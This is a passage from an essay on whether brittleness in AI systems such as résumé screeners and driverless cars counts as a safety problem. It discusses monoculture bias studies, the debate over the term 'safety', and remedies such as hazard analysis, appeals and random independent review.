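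### The objection that people are brittle too

People make the same kinds of mistakes. Recruiters respond to names, and some no doubt have private rules as arbitrary as the one about shoelaces. If software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, delaying it for safety reasons causes harm. Waymo's figures on injury crashes are a strong example, because a delay in replacing worse drivers could lead to deaths.

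People's mistakes arguably differ more from one another than AI systems' mistakes do. Bommasani and colleagues noted in a 2022 paper that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in one large study of American employers.

Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 30% of qualified people, independently of one another, and a model shared by all employers wrongly rejects 10%. A qualified candidate who applies to ten employers would get three wrong rejections on average from the recruiters and one from the model. But with human recruiters, about six qualified candidates in a million would be rejected by all ten employers, compared with one in ten under the shared model.

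Choosing the model over the recruiters makes sense if the goal is to minimize mistakes, but not if it is to keep anyone from losing every chance. Real recruiters are less independent than the ones in this comparison, since they share prejudices as well as reasonable standards. The objection is strongest for driving, where each crash does its own damage and a lower crash rate helps nearly everyone on the road, and weaker for hiring, where a second opinion is very useful.

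### The objection that better models will solve it

Many of the failures in earlier sections came from weak systems, and the strongest models no longer make some of those mistakes. A shared model also has the advantage that its owner can fix every copy at once. Waymo can update the software in its whole fleet, whereas nobody can correct thousands of recruiters overnight. If models keep improving, the number of shared mistakes might become negligible.

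*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether improvement has this effect. The researchers tested ten freely downloadable language models from ten developers, each in two versions. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the post-trained version was trained further to be a useful assistant. Each model chose between two fictional job candidates. The researchers varied one candidate's race, sex and age, and asked each question 20 times, reversing the candidates' order in half of them.

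A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. Each model would favor the rival for about half of the candidates, so if the models chose independently, roughly 1% of candidates would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6% and the post-trained models 17.3%.

Most of this increase probably came from better judgement. Differences in skills, degrees and past jobs explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3%, and models that recognise the stronger candidate will agree more often. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

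The same training can therefore improve a model's choices and give it a bias that its competitors share. The study does not show that this will continue. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor and were far from the strongest of late 2026. The study also defined being excluded as losing to one particular rival, not as failing to find work.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each employer alone. Two employers who use the same ranking overlook the same good candidates, whom the second employer might have spotted with a separate ranking.

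The result shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. A model that made no mistakes would produce no shared ones, so the objection is right about the error-free models that developers are working towards. But it gives employers little guidance on what to do with the models they have now.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

Some researchers would accept all of this but still object to calling brittleness a safety problem. Money and attention for AI safety are limited, and people use the term to warn about systems that might cause a catastrophe or escape human control. If it also covers bad captions and unfair résumé scores, a company could improve its comment filter and claim progress on safety while neglecting far greater dangers. Discrimination also already has its own laws, experts and vocabulary.

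*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* partially supports this objection. Amodei and colleagues list fairness, privacy and security as important concerns but distinguish them from accidents, the paper's subject. They define an accident as a case where designers had a goal in mind but the system they built produced harmful and unexpected results. They also think systems that only make recommendations usually have less potential for harm than machines that act directly on the world.

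"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats small accidents as safety problems, as well as catastrophes. It says that discussing accidents does not require extreme scenarios, which can lead to needless speculation. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot, which might wash a pet with soap because it has never encountered one. Failure on unfamiliar input is one of the paper's five safety problems. By the paper's definition, Amazon's résumé scorer also had an accident, since its designers wanted it to find good engineers but it penalized the word "women's". The paper also says that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm. That now seems less convincing, because people often follow recommendations. In one study, participants copied a simulated AI's bias when choosing whom to interview.

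Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, accept that these categories capture some real failures but criticise them for focusing on the designer's intentions and the technology. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in Florida after failing to distinguish a truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the software at any time, and investigators blamed both his overreliance on it and Tesla's ineffective way of checking that drivers were paying attention. Raji and Dobbe therefore look for causes in company culture, training and supervision, and want the people a system affects to help decide what counts as safe.

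They also discuss harms that are not accidents. Netflix released its users' viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations, and faced a lawsuit over their privacy. A definition based on what designers intended misses cases where a company gets the result it wanted but harms other people.

Other critics first ask whether the product works at all. They argue that policymakers often debate the values of a system that has never been shown to do its job. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) adopts part of this position. It lists product functionality failures among the risks of general-purpose AI and mentions misleading advertising as a possible cause.

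On all three views, ordinary failures of existing systems are worth preventing. The views differ on where to look for the cause, and therefore on the remedy. After the Uber crash in Tempe, someone focused on distribution shift would improve the classifier, Raji and Dobbe would improve the supervision of operators, and someone concerned with functionality would ask whether the car was ready for public roads. The investigators' findings support all three responses.

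The argument continues. In 2025 Dobbe published a response to the International AI Safety Report entitled *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

People call a toaster unsafe without expecting a catastrophe, so ordinary engineering usage favours the broader meaning. The worry about attention is still reasonable, and the simplest way to address it is to name the harm. An employer learns more from "this screener could shut deaf applicants out of most jobs" than from "this screener is unsafe", and nobody will mistake the first statement for a warning about human extinction.

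### What the safety view changes in practice

A developer who sees brittleness as a performance problem collects more data and tries to raise average performance. One who sees it as a safety problem also does a hazard analysis, which starts with the losses to prevent and works backwards to the conditions that could cause them. For a résumé screener, the loss might be that a qualified person cannot find work. One hazardous condition would be that the software can reject an application on its own, and a suitable rule would require a person to read some of the rejected applications.

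Hazard analysis does not require anyone to foresee every mistake. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a ship needs lifeboats whatever might sink it. Hazard analysis can also find dangers in parts that work correctly. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because its landing legs produced a normal burst of signals when they unfolded. The software registered these as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines too early.

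Hazard analysis takes expert time, and acting on its conclusions may reduce an organisation's speed or output. Dulac and colleagues argue that removing a hazard is often cheaper than adding protective devices. They cite air traffic control, where generous distances between aircraft give controllers time to correct mistakes. Their evidence is case studies, mostly from aerospace, and none concern hiring or moderation. An analysis is also useless if managers override it. The Space Shuttle programme had just over 4,000 components in its most critical category, and the Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

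Limits on use keep a system away from tasks it handles badly. Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer adviser, based on IBM's Watson, that a Texas hospital spent $62 million on. It learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept patient records out of reach, and it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers. The project ended before doctors trusted it with patients. A version for genetic data, which is structured and consistently recorded, did better. Limits also give up the benefits the system would have brought where they apply. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, a freeway ban that protects road crews may expose passengers to more crashes.

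Worst-case tests report the weakest result alongside the average. In the pymetrics data, examining each position separately revealed disparities that the company's own overall analysis had missed. These tests need more data and more careful statistics, because someone who runs hundreds of them will find some differences by chance. Before the researchers corrected for this, 136 of 772 positions seemed to disadvantage Black applicants, and afterwards about 82 did. They also had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so this kind of test still misses very small groups.

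Incident reporting lets one organisation learn from another's failures. It has worked best where failures are visible and investigators can demand records, as after the Tempe crash, when Uber changed how its software tracked objects. Reporting takes staff time and exposes companies to legal risk, and others can learn from a failure only after someone has suffered a loss.

Reporting is much harder in hiring, where the applicant and the employer may both be unaware of a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators use their investigative powers to obtain data from software suppliers, who can follow one applicant across many employers. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, but the researchers acknowledge that their findings may discourage other companies from doing the same.

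People also need a way to stop a system and to appeal against its decisions. The Tesla crash shows that a stop control is not enough if the user is unprepared to use it. An appeal has to reach someone who judges the case afresh, because reviewers who see the software's recommendation tend to follow it. These reviews take time. The average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications and produced about 1,000 rejections. If one rejected applicant in ten appealed and each review took ten minutes, an employer would spend about 17 hours on reviews per position. Appeals also favour people who suspect a mistake and have the confidence to complain.

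Creel and Hellman suggest a remedy that does not depend on complaints, which is to apply a second, separate method of judgement to some randomly chosen cases. Suppose ten employers share the model that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified candidates. Each sends a random tenth of its rejections to an independent reviewer, who recognises a qualified candidate 80% of the time. A wrongly rejected candidate then has an 8% chance of rescue at each employer, and the share of qualified candidates whom all ten reject falls to

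0.20 × (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ = 8.7%

Reviewing a tenth of the rejections would thus prevent more than half of the complete exclusions, but it would lower each employer's error rate only from 20% to 18.4%. An employer that looked only at its own accuracy might decide the reviews were not worth the money.
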